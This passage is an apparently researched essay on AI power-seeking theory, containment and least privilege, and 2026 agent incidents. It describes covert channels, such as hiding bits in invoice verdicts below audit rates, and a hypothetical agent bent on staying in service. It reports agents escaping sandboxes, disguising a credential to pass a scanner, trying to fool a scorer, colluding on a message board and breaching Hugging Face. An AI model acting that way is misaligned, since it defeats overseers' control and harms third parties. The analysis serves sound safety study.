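where V(s) is the most reward an agent with a given goal could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s to begin with. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor at the front keeps the total finite when γ is close to 1.

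In one of the paper's examples, an agent can shut down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it can't reverse the choice. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at whichever spot it prefers. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one spot and must leave the other each time it goes there. Suppose the rewards for shutdown and for each spot are random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. For a very far-sighted agent, the left-hand spot where it can stay has a power of about 0.58.

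In these theorems, "most" goals means most of the versions produced by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues proved that if one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the larger set as the smaller one. On the map, more of them favour going right than going left. They also proved that when an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, for any given state, most shuffled goals make it optimal not to end up there. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most goals favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to stay alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's real score.

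The agent's horizon also matters, because the additional options on the right have value only if it is long enough to include them. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so if every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best.

These results don't show that agents will harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense takes power from others. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe.

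Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement that decisions be optimal. Their result depends instead on whether a decision procedure can be retargeted, meaning that a change in its goal changes its choice. If there are more ways to direct the procedure toward outcomes that keep options open than toward outcomes that close them, it will tend to keep options open. They showed this for several quite different kinds of decision-maker and used the same reasoning to discuss what agents would learn to do in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

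### From optimal policies to trained models

Training doesn't pick a language model's goals by shuffling rewards, and Turner himself has questioned whether his theorems apply to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites his argument that trained policies don't optimise reward, and treats it as an open empirical question whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. The advantage formula for the test-fixing agent helps explain his argument, because training with it can change a model a great deal without making a high score the model's goal.

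Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close part of this gap. They assumed that the agent learns some goal in training, though not necessarily the one the reward expressed. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

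Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further unfamiliar states. If the agent prefers to shut down under some goal compatible with its training, and γ is high enough, the shutdown state must carry a higher reward than any state the agent could reach and keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one revisitable state gives a new goal that fits the training behaviour just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. Under the new goal the agent should stay on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly, whereas under the original goal it could collect that reward only once, by shutting down.

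If there are n revisitable states, every goal that favours shutdown can be grouped with n goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in such a group therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9.

A state counts towards n only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent reaches a state on its tenth step and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.67 when γ is 0.8, so the state doesn't count for the more short-sighted agent. As γ rises, states further away start to count, and the share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown goes up.

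The 90% shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it rests on six simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The most doubtful is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents' preferences about things their reward didn't cover depended partly on earlier training, which is some evidence that training doesn't pick all compatible goals with equal probability. Two of the other assumptions also favour survival: rewards are never negative, so continuing to run never lowers the total, and none of the states from training can be reached from the new situation. The analysis also applies poorly to a goal that is complete once the tests pass, because running longer adds nothing to it.

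Thorstad objects to using the number of states to predict what agents will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room on Turner's map, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, we would have an easy way to make AI systems safe. Thorstad is inclined to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same. But if that is right, counting states is not a reliable way to predict behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is only one state is little evidence that an agent will avoid it.

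Thorstad also asks how easily an agent could have had the shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a valid reward function, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options produces many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. The same applies to a model that has learned in training at least roughly what people value.

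This criticism seems right if the theorems are read as forecasts, since they give no probability that a particular trained model will resist its limits. They do show that a far-sighted agent whose goals are arbitrary with respect to its limits will normally have a use for more access. How arbitrary a trained model's goals are depends on its training, so counting arguments can't settle it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, takes a similar line. It treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and concludes that the philosophical critiques don't remove the safety concern but do change what experiments have to show.

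A model's reason to push against its limits also depends on how much power it could gain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the instrumental argument as partly true, but finds it more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A coding agent in a well-built sandbox has no such chance. If that analysis is correct, tight restrictions make power-seeking harder and also weaken the general case for expecting it.

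### An agent with nothing to gain outside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a theoretical design for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent whose goal gives it no use for the outside world. The design is meant to address the worry that a sufficiently capable reward-maximiser would take control of the source of its reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere.

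BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again. There is also a time limit.

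BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and the operator has given all of that episode's rewards. So no change to the outside world can increase its reward, however clever BoMAI is.

The sealed room also removes the incentive that an impossible task gave the episode-bound coding agent to probe its sandbox. That agent could gain from probing because a library fetched through a hole in the sandbox could arrive before its work was graded. Nothing BoMAI sets in motion outside the room can affect it before its episode ends. This protection requires both the room and short-sightedness, since the room would not be enough to contain a far-sighted BoMAI, and the company would not be protected from a short-sighted agent that had a network connection.

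BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could learn something false. Cohen and colleagues point out that its rewards are stored in computer memory. An advanced agent's world model might treat the real reward as whatever number is stored there, and predict that the agent could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience would not rule this out.

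They therefore made BoMAI prefer explanations that need little memory. It considers a huge range of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get. The initial weight of each contains a factor

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the amount of memory the program may use for its predictions during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra memory cells cut the weight about a thousandfold. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that keeps track of it, so it should win.

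Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's own actions in that episode have caused. Their safety theorem is that

as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI uses only benign world-models) → 1.

They also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

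The safety proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the programs BoMAI considers, that every sufficiently accurate program that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence for the second, which is that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans.

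Cohen also offered prizes for objections in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a point about simulated aliens that predict accurately and can be described briefly. A world-model could apparently be compact and accurate yet contain something very different from a plain description of the room. Paul Christiano won $20 for distinguishing answers that look good to a human from answers that are good.

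Christiano's point holds even if the theorem is correct. BoMAI has a strong reason to persuade the operator that its work is excellent, whether or not it is. It might also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would hardly be credible, since the operator could make the threat harmless by doing nothing after he left. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, describes any power BoMAI would seek as limited to the box. That limit makes BoMAI unambitious, but the operator still has to be wary of what it tells him.

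The argument assumes that the agent acts only for the current episode's reward, so it fails if the agent values what happens afterwards. The door still ends the episode and the rewards are still final, but the agent now has a reason to influence later events. It can't leave the room, but its text can, in the operator's notes or in a patch that he takes away and installs. The agent might accept a lower reward now in exchange for a 5% chance of useful influence later, and the 12-episode calculation applies again. The memory penalty doesn't help, because it affects only what the agent believes about its reward, not what else it values.

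Cohen and colleagues could guarantee short-sightedness because they wrote it into the algorithm, which adds up expected reward only to the end of the episode. A language model learns whatever horizon it has, so a developer has no such line of code to check. Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments included simple agents that gave points away to later episodes, warn in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a learning algorithm can keep a learner from responding to incentives that are already present. An apparently innocuous change to the algorithm can then expose those incentives, and the learner's behaviour may change sharply even though its task has stayed the same.

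## Which limits can make a goal-directed model work like a tool?

A company that deploys a language model can't assume it is short-sighted like BoMAI, so it needs to know how well the sealed room works without that trait. The case for containment is that a technical limit works regardless of the model's goals. Without a network connection, the model can't send an email, whether the aim is to report a bug, satisfy its grader or copy itself to a rented server.

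The company can also test such a limit by trying to send something through the blocked connection, but it has no comparable test for the model's goals. However, a limit covers only the actions it blocks, and a model must be able to affect something to be useful. How much access does a useful agent need, and what could a model with its own aims do with that access?

### Walls, doors and tickets

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, because people who had no reason to trust each other ran programs on the same machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who checks the authority of anyone who wants to enter.

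One simple guard is a hardware register that holds two numbers for the running program, a base and a bound. If the base is 4,000 and the bound is 1,000, the program can use memory locations 4,000 to 4,999, and the hardware blocks a request for location 5,200. The program can't widen its own range because the hardware lets only a supervising program change the register. The check doesn't depend on the program's purpose, so a payroll program with a bug is blocked in the same way as a program written by a thief.

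Least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage that accidents and errors can do. Two of the other principles matter just as much for an AI agent. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless someone has granted it, so a file everyone forgot about stays closed. "Complete mediation" means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. A harness that checks only the commands its designers expected the agent to use doesn't meet this standard.

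A computer system can control access by keeping a list of who may use each object, or by giving each program tickets for the objects it may use. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a ticket a "capability", meaning an unforgeable token that lets its holder use one particular object, not a model's level of ability. A program that starts with only a ticket for reading the invoice folder can't open the payroll file, even if it knows the file's name. The stray password that the test-fixing agent found was a poor ticket because anyone who read it could use it. In a proper ticket system, the operating system keeps the tickets where programs can't copy or invent them.

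Access controls don't limit what a program does with the data it is allowed to read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information to nobody except its caller. He had in mind a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The system has to stop the program from writing to its owner's files or sending messages. But the program could also encode the data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure. Even read access can leak data. If the system locks a file while someone is reading it, the program can send data by opening and closing a file in a pattern, which its owner can read by watching the lock. Where a channel had to stay open, Lampson wanted the caller to determine what went into it.

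None of these papers treats the barriers as perfect. Saltzer and Schroeder report that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems all found ways to get unauthorised access. Such flaws can survive for years because ordinary users don't try improper routes. A model that searches for improper routes tests a system much harder than years of ordinary use does.

### Enforced permissions in an AI agent

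Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), applies these ideas to language-model agents. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data, such as a line in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. An ordinary agent reads its user's request and the invoice as one stream of text, and may follow instructions in either.

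CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but not the untrusted documents, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the documents and extracts values from them, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against written policies. If an account number came from an email, for example, a policy can block a payment to that account or require the user's consent.

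The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Many companies would accept that reduction of about one-twelfth.

But this guarantee is too narrow for a company with a disloyal model. CaMeL was designed for cases where the data might be hostile but the planning model is honest. A planner with a hidden goal could write the wrong account number directly into its program, and the software couldn't trace the number to a suspicious document. A policy that allowed payments only to registered suppliers would still block the transfer, because it applies regardless of who chose the number. To contain the planner as well, the company would have to write all its policies that way. That would mean more refusals and more questions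 for the user, which the 77% figure doesn't account for.

### An invoice checker at three settings

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and uses a model to compare each one with its purchase order and delivery record. No one knows that the model has acquired the goal of staying in service for as many years as possible.

At the first setting, the agent can read copies of the documents and answer "pay" or "hold" for each invoice. It has no network connection and no memory between sessions, and a conventional program makes the payments, so it can't contact anyone or pay a supplier who hasn't sent an invoice. But it still chooses which invoices to approve, so it could approve inflated ones from the firm that hosts it, or hold up payments to a competitor whose product might replace it. It could also do accurate work in the hope of earning wider permissions, in which case the company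 gets what it wanted for as long as the permissions stay narrow.

The verdicts could carry a message too. Ten thousand answers with two options each can hold 10,000 bits, but only if the agent ignores the invoices altogether. If it can get no more than 1% of them wrong without attracting attention, information theory limits the message to

H(0.01) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per invoice.

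That is about 800 bits a month, or 100 characters of plain text, and someone has to be able to read it. The reader could be the model itself, because the company wipes the agent's memory after each session but keeps a payment history, which the agent sees again the next month.

Staff can look for false verdicts by rechecking a random sample. If they recheck 5%, the chance of missing all f false verdicts is 0.95^f, which is 95% for one false verdict, 36% for twenty and 0.6% for a hundred. Random checks are therefore good at finding a sustained scheme but will usually miss a single large fraud, so staff should also check every invoice big enough to matter on its own. They may still mistake deliberate false verdicts for accidental errors, since ordinary models make mistakes too.

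The company then gives the agent a shell, a command line through which it can write and run programs, because some invoices arrive as damaged files or strange spreadsheets. The agent still answers with one word, but the surrounding system, which previously had to handle two possible words, now has to withstand any program the model can write. This is true even if the shell runs in a fresh sandbox with no network and the company destroys the sandbox after every session, which would leave the stated limits almost unchanged.

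With the shell, the agent could look for flaws in the sandbox, use credentials that someone forgot to remove, or start a process meant to outlast the session. If the company reuses the sandbox, the agent could leave notes or altered scripts for its later sessions. If employees like its file-conversion scripts and run them elsewhere, the agent's code will run with the employees' permissions. Sandbox flaws are a practical concern. *When the Agent Is the Adversary* (2026) starts from the disclosure in April 2026 that a frontier model had escaped its sandbox.

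Indirect permissions are easy to overlook at this setting. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user could ever access a file. One has to ask whether the user has access now, can change who has access, can change who is allowed to make that change, and so on. The invoice agent might have no right to edit the list of approved suppliers, yet be able to edit a settings file that determines who has that right.

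At the third setting, the company also lets the agent email suppliers about discrepancies and pay the invoices it has approved. A model that wants to stay in service no longer needs a flaw. It could:

- pay for computing power or services outside the company;
- invite a supplier to bill for something nobody ordered;
- send company records to any address;
- make promises that the company feels obliged to keep;
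- recommend its own renewal to managers, and delay any complaints about its work.

O'Reilly, a security researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security (2026), explained that an attacker with an agent's credentials could impersonate its operator and send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. The attacker could also filter or rewrite the messages that the operator sees. A model with its own goals would have those credentials from the start. The Coalition for Secure AI treats failures of authority separately from failures of containment. In most of the incidents it discusses, the agent used network access it already had rather than escaping from a sandbox.

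The company can take back much of this power without giving up the service. It can allow payments only to registered suppliers, for the amount on a matching order, and up to $20,000 a day. If staff review the account every five days, improper payments can't exceed $100,000 between reviews. The company can also require a second person, using a separate system, to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege, comparing it to a bank deposit box with two keys, which no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open.

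Email is harder to limit by quantity, since one message may do all the damage. But most emails about invoices follow a pattern, so the company could give the agent a few templates with blanks for the invoice number and the disputed amount. The agent would then have most of the usefulness of the third setting with little more freedom than it had at the first. This strongly supports containment, at least for routine work, because most of the dangerous permissions were general-purpose ones that the job never required.

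### Channels that stay open

Even the best version of the invoice agent produces an answer that somebody uses. A one-word verdict leaves little room for anything else, and a clerk can check it against the documents. The test-fixing agent's patch has far more room for a hidden weakness, and a business plan has more still. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a system can cause trouble even if it only makes plans. A good plan uses the resources of the person who asked for it, and the AI itself may be one of the most effective. The system might then recommend giving itself more to do. This might be good advice, but the recommendation would read the same if the system had a hidden goal.

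The answer takes effect through people, and training can give a model a reason to influence them. Drexler distinguishes two ways of optimising advice. If training rewards the eventual result, the model does best by choosing the message m that maximises

the sum over actions a of P(the client does a | m) × (the value of a).

The model gains by using its message to steer the client towards the action it rates highest. Training can instead reward it for predicting what would happen if the client took each action, so that it gains nothing from the client's choice. For example, training would reward the invoice agent for accurately stating that the bill exceeds the order by $400, whatever the clerk does about it.

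Drexler acknowledges that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". Like MONA, his remedy removes a training incentive but does nothing about a goal the model already has. A model whose goal favoured one of the client's options could make the predictions for the others look worse. The client would have to check the predictions against actual results, which might take years for long-term plans.

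Shared software is the third channel. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that any mechanism shared by several users could carry information between them, and recommend sharing as little as possible. The invoice agent probably shares a processor and storage with other programs, so it could signal to one of them by varying how long it takes over each invoice. The company could prevent this by releasing all the verdicts at six o'clock every evening. Lampson proposed this kind of solution, which would delay the verdicts by a few hours. Giving every agent its own hardware would be more thorough, but sharing hardware is much of the reason computing is cheap.

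Timing signals are slow and need a receiver, so they are better suited to leaking a password than to running a secret business. Shared code is a more powerful channel, because an agent that can write to a library other machines install from can run its programs on those machines too. If the company uses a second copy of the same model to audit the first, both copies probably have whatever goal training left in one of them, and the auditor might be able to interpret a pattern in the verdicts that means nothing to a person. Drexler expects collusion among AI systems to be fragile and easy to disrupt, but using two identical copies is a poor way to disrupt it.

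### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's case for containment is that people want tasks done, and tasks don't require an agent with open-ended goals. In a 2018 talk he described AI systems as performing services, each in bounded time and with bounded resources. A large enough collection of services could match the abilities of a general superintelligent agent without containing one. It could translate, design spacecraft, care for patients and develop new services on request.

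Developers could control these services without understanding how they work internally. Drexler lists several methods, including limiting the information a service receives, resetting it after each job, training it on a narrow curriculum and combining specialised services for complex tasks. Developers can also monitor which other services each one calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to one that synthesises neurotoxins should trigger a warning. The invoice job fits this scheme well because one service can read the documents, another can compare the figures, and a conventional program can make the payment.

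He also argues that stronger optimisation can make such a service safer, because effective optimisation for a bounded task removes whatever doesn't contribute to it. The components will then have no "spare time to daydream about world domination". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims the opposite, that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective, and so behave more like agents.

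The two claims concern different kinds of training. Drexler's is plausible for a system that is trained only on invoices and penalized for every wasted calculation. But developers now usually train one general model on a huge variety of long tasks and then use copies of it for everything. The copy that checks invoices can also write malware and negotiate a contract, and assigning it to invoices doesn't remove whatever goals it has. A company can still give that copy a narrow role, but the safety then comes entirely from the role's limits.

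Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler at length, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He added that many tasks don't divide neatly, such as writing his own comments. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing.

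Something also has to combine the services. Ngo expected that an overseer able to combine them for any task would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning skills and perhaps arbitrarily long training episodes. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the harmless services to pursue them. CaMeL's planner has the same role on a small scale, which is why its honesty matters so much.

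Ngo's other objection was economic. A firm has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI carries it out. The firm's decisions may end up being made by a single system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

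Ngo's predictions have so far been more accurate than Drexler's. The leading AI products of 2026 are general models that plan and carry out long tasks themselves. But Drexler intended his model partly as a recommendation, and companies can still follow it where work can be divided into separate steps. Checking invoices is easy to divide because each step has a clear input and output. Repairing a large program is harder to divide, since the right change in one file often depends on an understanding of many others. Working within Drexler's limits will therefore be easy for some jobs and impractical for others. He describes the safety advantages of services as mitigating the control problem for general agents, and doesn't claim to have solved the whole problem.

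### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the case for outside limits from single systems to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to modify its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think other writers give up too soon on preventing capable systems from gaining power, and so rely entirely on giving powerful systems the right goals.

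Their main argument against relying on the model begins with misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the user does next. To judge, it would need extensive access to the user's personal information, which would violate least privilege and create new risks. They conclude that the main defences should be downstream, such as email filters, browser protections and access controls. These defences also work against a misaligned model, since a fraudulent email is equally dangerous whether the user or the model came up with it.

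Narayanan and Kapoor prefer intermediate methods to having a person approve every action. They think that person would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. The methods they favour include audits, monitors that alert a person only when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt the system at a set threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. A simpler, more reliable AI system could also oversee a more capable one. For the invoice agent, reversibility might mean holding each payment for two days before it becomes final.

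Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to filter out bad systems before giving them important work. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible will fail its first trial. This argument is persuasive for systems that misunderstand instructions, but much less so for a model with a long-range goal, which could check invoices impeccably for a year to gain permission to make payments. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

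In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the training method at issue here, reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long time horizon. They call it notorious for producing misalignment and give the example of a boat-racing agent that circled forever to collect points. They expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The boat-racing agent fits that expectation, but coding agents trained on the results of long tasks have since become very effective.

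Persuasion matters to the case made in *AI as Normal Technology* because a model that could talk its overseers into anything would make most outside limits useless. The paper predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It argues that existing tests tell us little about this because participants stand to lose very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. The AI Futures Project's critical response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that a few people are already far more persuasive than the rest, and that there is no reason to place the upper limit at the best human.

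Containment can fail well before that limit becomes relevant, because a model can get its work approved just by making it look routine. A clerk who approves a false invoice loses nothing personally, while a proper check might take her an hour. An engineer who accepts a long patch without reading it goes home earlier.

The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while AI systems are near the human level, and that it could buy time to find something better, but it objects to relying on control after that. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but if Israel's intelligence service is determined to get your data, nothing you do will help. Intelligence agencies face opponents of that kind, and they don't rely on computer security alone but also put great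 effort into making sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side.

The comparison with Mossad overstates the difficulty of containment in one respect, because Mossad begins with money, staff and equipment, while a contained model begins with whatever the company gives it. A disloyal employee is a much closer comparison, since the invoice agent at the third setting is an insider with legitimate access. Besides locks, a sensible employer uses spending limits and second signatures to protect itself from its finance director, and these two controls work against most embezzlers. Whether they would work against a far more capable insider depends on which channels remain open, and above all on whether anyone can still judge the insider's work.

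In September 2026, after a series of incidents with real agents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised parts of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They still expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment, and they maintain that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. But they don't consider the control of AI agents a solved problem, and they think solving it will take more than thirty-year-old security methods. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

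The AI Futures Project raised a similar doubt in its response, arguing that the most aggressive companies, not the most careful, would determine how fast people adopted AI. Least privilege would have been little trouble for the invoice company, but somebody had to work out which permissions the job needed before the agent started, whereas giving the agent a shell and a general-purpose credential would have taken five minutes.

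## What happened when persistent models met limits in 2026?

The invoice company is imaginary, but in July and August 2026 three organisations described what real agents had done when a limit stood in the way of finishing a task. The organisations were the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Some agents broke through a technical limit. Others had no technical limit to break, because somebody had left it out by mistake or the testers had chosen not to use one.

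### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave staff limited, monitored use of a general-purpose model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. One test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted the result publicly.

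An instructed limit and a technical limit both failed here, but the harm was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the submission, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would approve.

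OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added the monitor that watches a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the problem sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. In another, the model tried to get into other employees' computing environments.

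OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. On the same day, it realised that some of its agents had probably broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the break-in began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work so that it could measure their full ability.

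Each agent's instructions allowed it to use only the specified flaw. Each ran in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. But the agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to the same internal package store, a server that holds copies of public software.

Agents had been misusing this store since the spring. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to write their own. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a credential for the store. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this activity.

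A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down, and staff investigating the outage discovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders still didn't know how much the agents' messages mattered.

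The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, soon after the cyber tests restarted, an agent reached a public web page through a different flaw in the same store.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, one of which started a new message board in the rebuilt store on the evening of 8 July. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI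 had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret text without using the specified flaw. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject such answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

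This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about how the scorer operated. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's systems. As the attack accelerated, agents dropped other projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part overall.

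They ran code on 41 worker machines in Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator access to one computing cluster, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached a live product. They used a stranger's account at another company to store stolen material, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. According to OpenAI, none of this affected its own customers' data.

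OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly at around 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion, when agents were taking control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Its staff connected this to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

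OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and has extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

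### A connection left open by mistake

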